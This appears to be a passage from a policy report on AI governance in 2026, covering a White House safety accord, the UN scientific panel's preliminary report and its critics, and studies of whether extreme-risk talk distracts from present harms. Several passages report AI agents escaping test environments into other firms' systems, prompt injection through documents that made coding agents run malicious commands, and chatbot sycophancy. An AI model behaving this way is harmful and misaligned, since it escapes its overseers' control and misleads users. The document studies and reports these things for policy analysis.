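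On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest. The controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

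None of the four layers covers discrimination, privacy or jobs. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the signatories wrote that controls should cover areas "like" the ones they named. A company could therefore add controls for bias, but it has no obvious reason to do so under the Trump administration.

The accord imposes no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". On 3 December the White House published dates for each commitment, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

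| By the end of | What each company should have |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | An in-house safety team, an outside auditor and a public schedule for technical controls |
| January 2027 | Minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, a board committee meeting on compliance |

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies choose and pay them, and an audit of whether controls work as intended depends heavily on what the company intended. The government's own testers have also become somewhat less independent of politics. Their institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has had three names in three years. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

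The accord fairly clearly did not crowd out federal work on bias. Its signatories adopted a narrow version of safety, which meets the first condition of the crowding-out test, but that work had already lost its support in 2025, before the accord, when the same administration was also hostile to safety. The accord could still make it harder for the work to recover if Congress turns the accord's four layers into law and considers the job done.

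The environment fared worse at the same meeting. Trump repeated his support for a rapid expansion of data centres, which many communities oppose because of their electricity demand and effect on bills. He promised that the companies would make large contributions to those communities, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports. He held this position on data centres long before he took an interest in safety, so the accord probably does not explain it.

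Some present harms did gain attention in 2026. At their summit in Évian in June, the G7's leaders called for AI systems suited to the age of their users and for joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Child protection has support across the political spectrum, and few people in Washington describe it as censorship. Governments gave more attention to present harms they could treat as crimes or dangers to children, as with the British institute's work on fraud, than to discrimination, which fit neither category.

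### Whether the Report contributed to the return

The accord's signatories named cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that exceed their permissions. The Report's 2026 edition covers similar risks in its sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The EU's code also has much the same list. So did the safety plans of companies that signed the accord, before the Report's first full edition came out, which makes those companies a more likely source for the accord's wording than the Report.

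The timing also suggests that the Report did not drive the change. The second edition came out in early February 2026, and later that month the American delegation in Delhi rejected global governance. The administration changed course only after Mythos, and the accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments, some of them into other companies' systems. The administration also faced political pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

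The Report may have had more effect outside Washington. Tanner and colleagues describe a July 2026 discussion among policy specialists in which participants thought that international forums were starting to agree about AI's risks. They partly credited "major reports", including the Report and the UN panel's. This is the most direct testimony that the Report influenced an agenda in this period, but it is weak evidence. The speakers were anonymous, the summary doesn't say how many held the view, and people who attend such meetings are more likely than most officials to have read both reports.

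They saw common ground on a broader range of subjects than the accord covered, including labour market disruption, human autonomy and deepfake harassment as well as biological risks and cyberattacks. The Report's second edition includes all of these but not bias, which was also missing from the examples in the summary.

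## The UN scientific panel and the dispute over its priorities

Yoshua Bengio narrowed the Report's second edition partly to complement the UN scientific panel. The panel has the kind of broad mandate that the Report gave up, and covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in general, except for military uses. If safety-first framing is the reason expert reviews leave out bias or the environment, the panel is likely to cover these subjects more than the Report does.

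### How the UN created the panel

A UN advisory group first recommended a scientific panel on AI, and governments committed to one in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the General Assembly created the panel through a resolution adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and civil society. The panel supplies the evidence for these discussions but may not recommend policies.

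More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 seats. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres put forward his list in February 2026, the US asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the US and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate objected to the panel's existence, not its choice of subjects, calling it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because, its delegate said, the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

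Two other delegates raised issues that were later disputed. China's delegate wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Capacity-building here means helping countries that lack the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Britain's delegate urged the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

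The members come from 37 countries and serve for three years in a personal capacity. They include Hoda Heidari, the fairness researcher who helped write the Report's first edition but not its second, so the panel gained some of the expertise on bias that the Report had lost. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize and has documented how social media platforms spread disinformation. Bengio has less power on the panel than in the Report, because the panel's text has to represent a "broad consensus" of its members.

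Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, contributed money or services to the panel's work. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, but the three people who helped with editing and drafting answer to the panel on content. Governments do not approve the text line by line, whereas they do approve the IPCC's summaries that way. They may still influence the agenda, because the panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks that member states set.

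### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its findings on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Ressa told journalists that the members wrote the text in about a month and a half. The text shows signs of haste. For example, the executive summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, while the chapter on the economy uses 1940 for what appears to be the same statistic.

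The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven domains: the science of AI and its likely course; its uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance.

The panel writes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It repeatedly cites the Report's second edition, from which it takes the "evidence dilemma." It also describes security flaws in AI agents. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in documents that coding agents would read, and up to 84% of their attempts got an agent to run a malicious command.

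Several other findings concern people who are already worse off. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes. AI systems also work poorly in most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

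The panel links this kind of neglect to where companies develop AI. The US has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, so they make many of the decisions about training data and safeguards.

Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show that AI had almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. This may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the American figure covers only young people in exposed jobs.

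### How much space each subject gets

The panel's findings fill 30 pages. The table groups the sections by main subject and measures each section's length from its first page to the first page of the next.

| Subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rights, information, culture and child safety | 9 | 30% |
| Testing, AI agents and security | 5 | 17% |
| Market concentration and the AI divide | 5 | 17% |
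| How AI works and where it may be heading | 4 | 13% |
| Useful applications and what they require | 3 | 10% |
| Governance and open-source AI | 3 | 10% |
| The economy and labour | 1 | 3% |
| **Total** | **30** | **100%** |

The wider mandate did change the emphasis. Rights and related subjects have nearly twice as many pages as testing, agents and security. Counting all the pages on how AI works with testing, agents and security would only make the two groups equal, and much of that material is basic explanation, such as why a chatbot can write a fluent but false sentence. In the Report's second edition, by contrast, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control take up 43% of the pages on specific risks.

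The Report's second edition has seven pages on biological and chemical weapons, while the UN panel gives them little more than one entry in a list of evidence gaps. The General Assembly had excluded military subjects from the panel's scope, and the panel decided that the exclusion covered some malicious uses of biology and chemistry.

Whether the panel replaced what the Report dropped is a separate question.

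| Subject dropped from the Report | Pages in the Report's 2025 edition | Coverage in the panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 11 | One bullet point and one evidence gap |
| Bias | 8 | A few short passages |
| Market concentration | 5 | About two pages |
| Privacy | 5 | Short passages on surveillance and data collection |
| Copyright | 5 | Two passing mentions |
| Global divide in AI research | 4 | About three pages, as part of a wider AI divide |

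The panel took up the two subjects that concern unequal power between countries and companies, but barely covered the environment, bias and copyright. This is partly because its findings are far shorter than the Report's 2025 edition. But that edition gave the environment 13% of its pages on specific risks, and the same share of the panel's findings would be about four pages. The panel also doesn't discuss employers who use AI to monitor or dismiss workers, another subject the Report dropped. Neither document therefore gives officials a current expert review of biased hiring software.

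The panel may fill some of these gaps. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and in July it planned shorter thematic briefs on subjects including the environment and child safety. It published its first brief, on loss of control, after AI agents had breached another company's systems. A panel that responds to events will tend to address sudden incidents before slow harms, whatever its mandate.

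### The missing method for ranking risks

The most detailed criticism came a week after publication from a group at Umeå University in Sweden. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask why the panel "foregrounds frontier AI and catastrophic risk" and gives less attention to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They observe, without alleging bad faith, that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They argue that without a published method for ranking topics, readers can't tell whether a subject is prominent because it matters most or because of who sits on the panel.

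Their description is partly wrong, because frontier risks don't get the most pages, though they do come early. The chapter on evidence opens with a graph of rising test scores, followed by a section on how AI is outpacing attempts to measure it. In its press release, the United Nations (2026) also stressed catastrophe, quoting Bengio on "catastrophic harm" and Ressa on risks "to our species". Someone who followed the launch but didn't read the full text could easily think the panel had written mainly about extreme risks.

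The complaint about method still holds after the count, because the panel writes that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks but does not explain how it identified them. Disinformation and persuasion, which are Ressa's field, also have several pages, while the economy has one. The panel's composition could therefore explain more of its priorities than Tucker and colleagues suggest, beyond its attention to frontier AI.

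Bengio had defended the panel's approach at the launch, before these critics published. He told journalists that truth and preferences are different and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted", according to the United Nations transcript. The panel therefore establishes facts and leaves policy to the Dialogue. The risk of distortion is a good reason not to recommend policies, but it doesn't settle which facts to collect. Even if findings about carbon emissions and deceptive AI are both true, the panel still has to decide how many of its 30 pages to give each.

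### Consensus, evidence and interests

Tucker and colleagues also think the panel hid its disagreements. Its mandate is to document them as well as the consensus, but the members say only that they broadly agree and that nobody has to endorse every point. Ressa presented the consensus as a strength, calling the text "the minimum we all agree on" and saying that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. On her account, a few members who worried about extinction could not have imposed their views on the rest. But a text written this way may leave out a view that ten of the 40 members hold for good reasons.

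The panel does show disagreement in places, such as its economic forecasts, which range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, with wages falling sharply. It shows less disagreement about the future of AI itself. The section on future trajectories describes a single path towards self-improving agents and mentions shortages of energy and data only as obstacles on the way, although Bengio told journalists at the launch that some researchers believe progress has reached a plateau while others expect it to continue exponentially.

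The third objection is that the panel relies on evidence from AI companies or organisations close to them, even though it warns that companies design most of the safety tests of their own models. The clearest example is its account of Mythos, which draws heavily on what the model's developer, Anthropic, published. Some of the evidence does come from outside Anthropic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of such models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to explain how it takes the source of such claims into account, which would be more practical than excluding developers' evidence.

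They also object that the panel names its donors without giving amounts or conditions and publishes no declarations of interests. Among other expert bodies, the European Medicines Agency puts individual members' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings, and the IPCC has a committee review them confidentially. The UN panel's list of members gives only names and countries.

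A fuller list would show relevant interests for both co-chairs. Bengio's LawZero works on preventing the loss of control that the panel warns about. Ressa runs the news site Rappler, and the panel writes that AI may affect the finances of journalism. Both facts are well known, but the interests of the 38 other members may not be. Tucker and colleagues propose more than disclosure. They want a committee to manage conflicts of interest, rules on when members must step aside, and a shared fund in place of donations from individual governments.

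Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, the website that published this critique and the two that follow, has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors. The article discloses both connections, and the critics ask the panel to disclose its own.

### Who is responsible for what AI does

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a crowding-out claim about language rather than topics, beginning with definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD removed both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored only the second. The UN panel's definition has neither phrase and describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and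 act".

The panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Salvaggio thinks wording like this makes AI look like an independent being rather than a company's product. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened the habit through training and then chose to release the chatbots. A regulator who sees sycophancy as a product defect can ask which training decision caused it and who approved the release, whereas one who sees it as the chatbot's own habit may try to study or contain the system instead. Salvaggio attributes the wording partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk, and argues that attention to what a system can do "crowds out the question of who structures it".

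The panel names human decisions more often than Salvaggio's criticism suggests. He quotes one bullet point that blames harm on "design and deployment decisions" and treats it as an exception. But the panel also writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", that private firms decide on safeguards and release, and that the law should give companies reasons to build safer systems. At the launch, Bengio said that AI "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". The criticism is better supported when it concerns the workers behind AI. The panel hardly mentions the people who label training data, and calls the data they produce a "bottleneck" for developers.

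Salvaggio's contrast between engineered and emergent behaviour is also too sharp. Developers can train a system and still fail to predict what it will do, just as a drug company can sell a medicine with a side effect it didn't expect. The company can be responsible in both cases. People can therefore worry that an AI agent may resist being shut down and still hold its developer liable, as long as they name the developer when they describe the danger.

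### Whether the UN's plans would concentrate power further

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, agrees with the panel that a few companies and countries control AI, but thinks the UN is making the problem worse. The panel also wants the benefits of AI to reach many more countries, which would require data centres, technical expertise and private investment. A country could pay local firms to build a data centre and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models, so giving its people more access to AI would also bring those same companies more business.

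The panel suggests that Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI may help. McNeil objects that if the fund relies on large technology firms for computing power, models or training, it could deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce. The strength of this objection depends on who pays for the fund and on what terms.

The panel warns that countries that rely on foreign models may gain access to AI but lose control over its standards and safeguards. It also points out that a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, although those users can also remove its safeguards. Governments had recently seen why withdrawal matters when, as Tucker and colleagues describe, an American export-control order in June 2026 made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days.

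McNeil's criticism, which has little to do with extreme risks, is that the UN avoids challenging the largest companies because it treats the spread of AI as necessary for development. If so, the UN is putting economic growth ahead of concerns about market power, much as governments put growth ahead of safety in 2025.

### The consultation before Geneva

From January 2026, the organisers of the Global Dialogue asked governments, companies, researchers and civil society what it should discuss. They received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). ITU is the UN agency for digital technologies and helped run the Dialogue.

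At first sight, this reverses the complaint that unions and rights groups made about Bletchley. Many people outside government asked for safety here, but governments put something else ahead of it. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials impose safety on a public that would rather talk about other things.

But the result depends on what the respondents meant by safety. The submission form, which the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reproduces, asked them to choose up to four of seven themes. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one theme, human rights was another, and transparency, accountability and human oversight was a third. An organisation could choose all three, so choosing safety didn't mean rejecting rights. The form didn't ask for an order of preference. The ranking presumably shows how often each group chose a theme,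 and a theme could come first because many respondents added it as their fourth choice.

The explanations show how widely the meaning varied:

- The Global Digital Justice Forum chose safety and cited the Report's 2026 edition on the growing evidence of harm from AI. A group concerned with justice was using the Report to support its own demands.
- The Institute for Human Rights and Business, in IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, called safety "foundational" because unreliable or insecure systems can cause large-scale harm.
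- CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, didn't tick the boxes for human rights or transparency, but proposed discussing both under the heading "AI Safety".

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics and policy, asked for human accountability, legal liability for AI products and "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". She also wanted human control of AI, which many people who worry about extinction would call safety. The consultation is therefore good evidence that safety in a broad sense is popular outside government, but it can't show how many respondents wanted more attention to extreme risks. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the wider public.

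Some groups had priorities closer to those the unions had before Bletchley. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for stronger accountability for large technology companies, labour protections, environmental sustainability, and money for capacity-building. These groups agreed with governments about funding capacity-building. Many countries have little influence over how companies build frontier AI, and their officials may see a lack of computing power and trained staff as the more urgent problem.

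CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, along with more than 1,000 organisations. The organisers had proposed four groups of themes, one of which was mainly about safety. At Bletchley, one of the four risk roundtables had been about harm to society.

Afterwards, the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of emerging agreement. The UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. None is specifically about the safety of advanced AI, although most groups outside government had put safety first. The list is much closer to what governments had asked for.

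The environment is also missing from the list. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, participants ask the organisers to name AI's environmental footprint as a priority at the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

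## Studies of whether extreme risks distract from present harms

Each summit, code or panel is a single case whose outcome has many possible causes. A few researchers have tested more generally whether attention to extreme risks distracts from present harms, using survey experiments, search data, grant records and news articles. Most of them studied the public, which is much easier to observe than a ministry.

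### The claim and its formal version

The AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces the two reasons the editors of *Nature* gave in 2023 for considering doomsday talk harmful. One is that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The other is that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the conversation while other communities have no part in it. Hanna and Bender made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*'s *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, citing harms such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography.

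Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the risks that governments discuss. They reviewed 167 papers on large AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination, but Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process gave priority to speculative catastrophes.

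Their review shows that researchers had documented many present harms, which establishes one side of the gap. They did not sort the summit or G7 documents in the same way, so the other side depends on their own reading and that of other critics. The newest paper in their sample dates from October 2023, the month before the summit.

Some critics make a different claim, that extreme risks are too unlikely to deserve much attention. If they were right, time spent on these risks would be wasted even if it took nothing away from work on bias. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that sixty years after a mathematician first described an "intelligence explosion", none of the developments it would require has appeared, while job losses, bias and concentrated computing power need governing now. In 2026, however, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, which has already weakened the case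 for treating loss of control as pure speculation.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* is more moderate. It recommends that policymakers understand the existential threat but spend most of their time on more urgent risks, because resources are limited. It welcomes the change of focus at the Paris summit, but little of the time freed there went to bias or privacy, which the closing statement did not mention.

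The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the larger a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. On this view, even if work on extreme risks had taken time from work on bias, that would not show that anyone had made a mistake. Price wants the same community to work on both, partly because he thinks separate specialists would waste resources.

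Swoboda and colleagues turn the critics' reasoning into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives, and a turn towards future risks by both companies and legislators.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. On companies, for example, they point out that Google's chief executive publicly called his own product's biased images "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline, which a company would not do if it wanted to keep everyone's attention on the distant future. They also doubt the second premise, because more attention to one kind of risk need not mean less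 attention to another.

A critic could stop claiming any of the four effects and still believe the conclusion. The simplest way for extreme risks to distract officials is to take up their time, which requires no hype, lobbying or new bills. Swoboda and colleagues reject the first premise, which answers the argument as newspapers present it but leaves open the factual question of whether extreme risks distract officials in this way.

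### Three experiments with headlines

The best-designed studies are three survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with 10,800 participants in total. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. They registered their 69 hypotheses before running the experiments they applied to, so they could not choose a hypothesis afterwards to fit the results.

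Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about the existential risks of AI, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined likelihood and impact, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

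The table shows how reading about existential risks changed people's ratings of present harms. The figures in brackets are P values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce a result that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted them upwards because testing dozens of hypotheses will produce some low values by chance. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
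|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is clearly different from zero. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both studies that used that scale. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

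The exception is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less if they happened, as the distraction claim predicts. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the difference is too small to justify ignoring the result.

Study 3 is a better reason for doubt. It had more participants, and each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. A rough calculation from its unadjusted P value of 0.45 puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. Chance may not explain the whole difference between the two studies. Half of the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American. Distraction might therefore occur in one country and not the other, but nobody has repeated the experiment in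 Britain alone.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary. But participants could give every risk a high rating, while the distraction claim is about what happens when people have to choose which risks to prioritize. Participants also answered right after reading a few headlines. Someone who hears about extinction every week for two years might react differently, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of such news.

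### A test that made people choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random, and had to choose the most and least compelling message in each set.

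Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction draws the public's attention away from everything else. But the researchers did not test messages about bias, privacy or the environment, and those about inequality also did poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, also an extreme risk, did moderately well. The study therefore shows that Americans respond to threats to jobs and children, but it provides little evidence about their interest in other present harms.

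The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, including the Seismic Foundation, and want governments to prevent the most severe risks. They recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children because this is more likely to create public demand for regulation. If campaigners follow the advice, people who fear extinction will draw attention to present harms rather than distract from them. A trade union might welcome the help, or it might suspect that its new allies will lose interest once the rules on frontier AI have passed.

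### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues argue that interest in present harms did not decline. They rely largely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which covered policies, Google searches, the social media followers of well-known critics, grants, and the history of environmentalism.

The new policies included Biden's executive order and bills in Congress on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and elections, all introduced between June and November 2023. The bills show that legislators had not forgotten present harms, although introducing a bill takes far less work than passing one. Grunewald counted the programme at the Bletchley summit as some evidence that extreme risks were crowding out present harms, but gave it less weight than the executive order.

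The search analysis is the most ambitious part. Comparing searches for "AI extinction" with searches for "algorithmic bias" would be misleading, because a famous new chatbot increases both. Grunewald therefore used a causal model, which in simplified form is:

interest in a topic = b × interest in existential risk + c × interest in AI generally + other causes

The number b is the estimated effect of existential risk on interest in the topic, after accounting for general interest in AI. A negative b would suggest distraction. Grunewald estimated b for 14 topics, using data from January 2022 onwards. The table shows six of these estimates in standard deviations, a unit based on how much interest in each topic usually varies.

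| Search topic | Estimated effect of existential risk | 95% interval | Overall change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 | +0.9 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

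An effect of 0.3 would move interest in a topic from its median to about the 62nd percentile, so even the larger effects are modest. For ten of the 14 topics, the interval includes zero. Among the other four, interest fell in copyright and AI ethics and rose in Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

Interest fell in two subjects and rose in one critic and one campaigning organisation. The dispute about extinction may have made its participants better known without making people more curious about the harms they wanted to discuss. Four results out of 14 are too few to establish this, but they are a reason not to treat interest in critics as interest in their causes.

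As the last column shows, searches for copyright rose a great deal after warnings about extinction became common in spring 2023. If the model is right, they would have risen slightly more without those warnings.

The model's estimates are only right if no hidden cause affects both sides of the equation, which Grunewald admits is unlikely. For example, a Senate hearing at which one witness warns of extinction and another describes deepfakes would increase searches for both, and this would appear in the model as an effect of one on the other. The figures also don't show how many people were searching. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the warnings of 2023, so there may have been too little interest in the subject to distract anyone.

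Critics of AI companies gained followers on Twitter at least as fast during and after the warnings as before. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender all had sudden jumps. The evidence on grants is closer to what the crowding-out claim is about, because money spent on one organisation can't go to another. These are the cases in which the same foundation supported the same organisation in both 2021 and 2023, converted to yearly amounts:

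| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford, Distributed AI Research Institute | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

All three organisations work on present harms, and all three received more funding. This is evidence against an immediate collapse in funding for such work, but three recipients are a small sample, and foundations often take months to decide on a grant. Ford made its 2023 grants in August, a few months after the warnings, and may have planned them before the warnings. The analysis also leaves out the funders of research on extreme risks, so it can't show whether those funders would have supported work on bias if extinction had never come up.

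Comparing AI with environmentalism didn't settle whether extreme risks distract from present harms either. Some people think climate change has drawn attention away from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but rich countries have still cleaned up much of their air.

Grunewald disclosed working in AI governance and feeling closer to those who worry about extinction. Grunewald describes each kind of evidence as weak alone and finds only "some reason" to think that present harms had not lost attention or resources. Grunewald also came to doubt that the question was important, since people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. That may be true of two researchers, but a ministry has to allocate its staff before people agree on the size of the risks.

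### Which risks the news covers

The *Nature* editors wrote that doomsday talk was "dominating debates about AI". *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has data that can be used to check this for the press. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract and classify the negative effects of AI described in English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It found such effects in 16,312 articles.

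| Type of risk | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, political deception |
| Legal and rights | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, weapons instructions |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy, water, emissions |

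Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13% of articles, nearly twice the share that mentioned existential risk, so existential risk did not dominate coverage by this measure. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of articles mentioning existential risk, at 9%. The shares add up to more than 100% because an article can mention several types of risk.

However, the count gives a front-page story about extinction the same weight as a short item on a privacy fine, even though readers don't weigh them equally. It also combines nearly three years of coverage. Detecting distraction would require comparing coverage of discrimination before and after spring 2023, when the warnings became frequent.

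The sample also includes no articles from Latin America or in languages other than English, and the researchers lost most of their articles to paywalls and broken links. They left out six types of risk that GPT-4o identified poorly, including concentration of power. The model put about 15% of 1,060 checked examples in a plainly wrong category. Errors of that size could change the order of the smaller categories but could hardly raise 7% to a majority.

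The environment received the least coverage, about a quarter as much as existential risk. Allaham and colleagues call this perplexing, given how much energy AI uses and how politically divisive climate policy is. Discrimination and privacy were well covered, though they should also have lost coverage if extinction had displaced the environment in the news.

### The American midterms of 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 provide a more recent test. Extreme risks had been in the news for months because of the break-ins by AI agents and, from late September, the White House accord. If people had only a limited amount of worry to spread across AI's risks, their concern about the other risks should have fallen.

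There is little sign that extreme risks distracted from present harms in the campaign, which was partly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, with little difference between Republicans and Democrats. Voters complained about electricity prices, water use and damage to the environment. Young union members in Michigan told a Democratic adviser that they feared for careers they had just begun.

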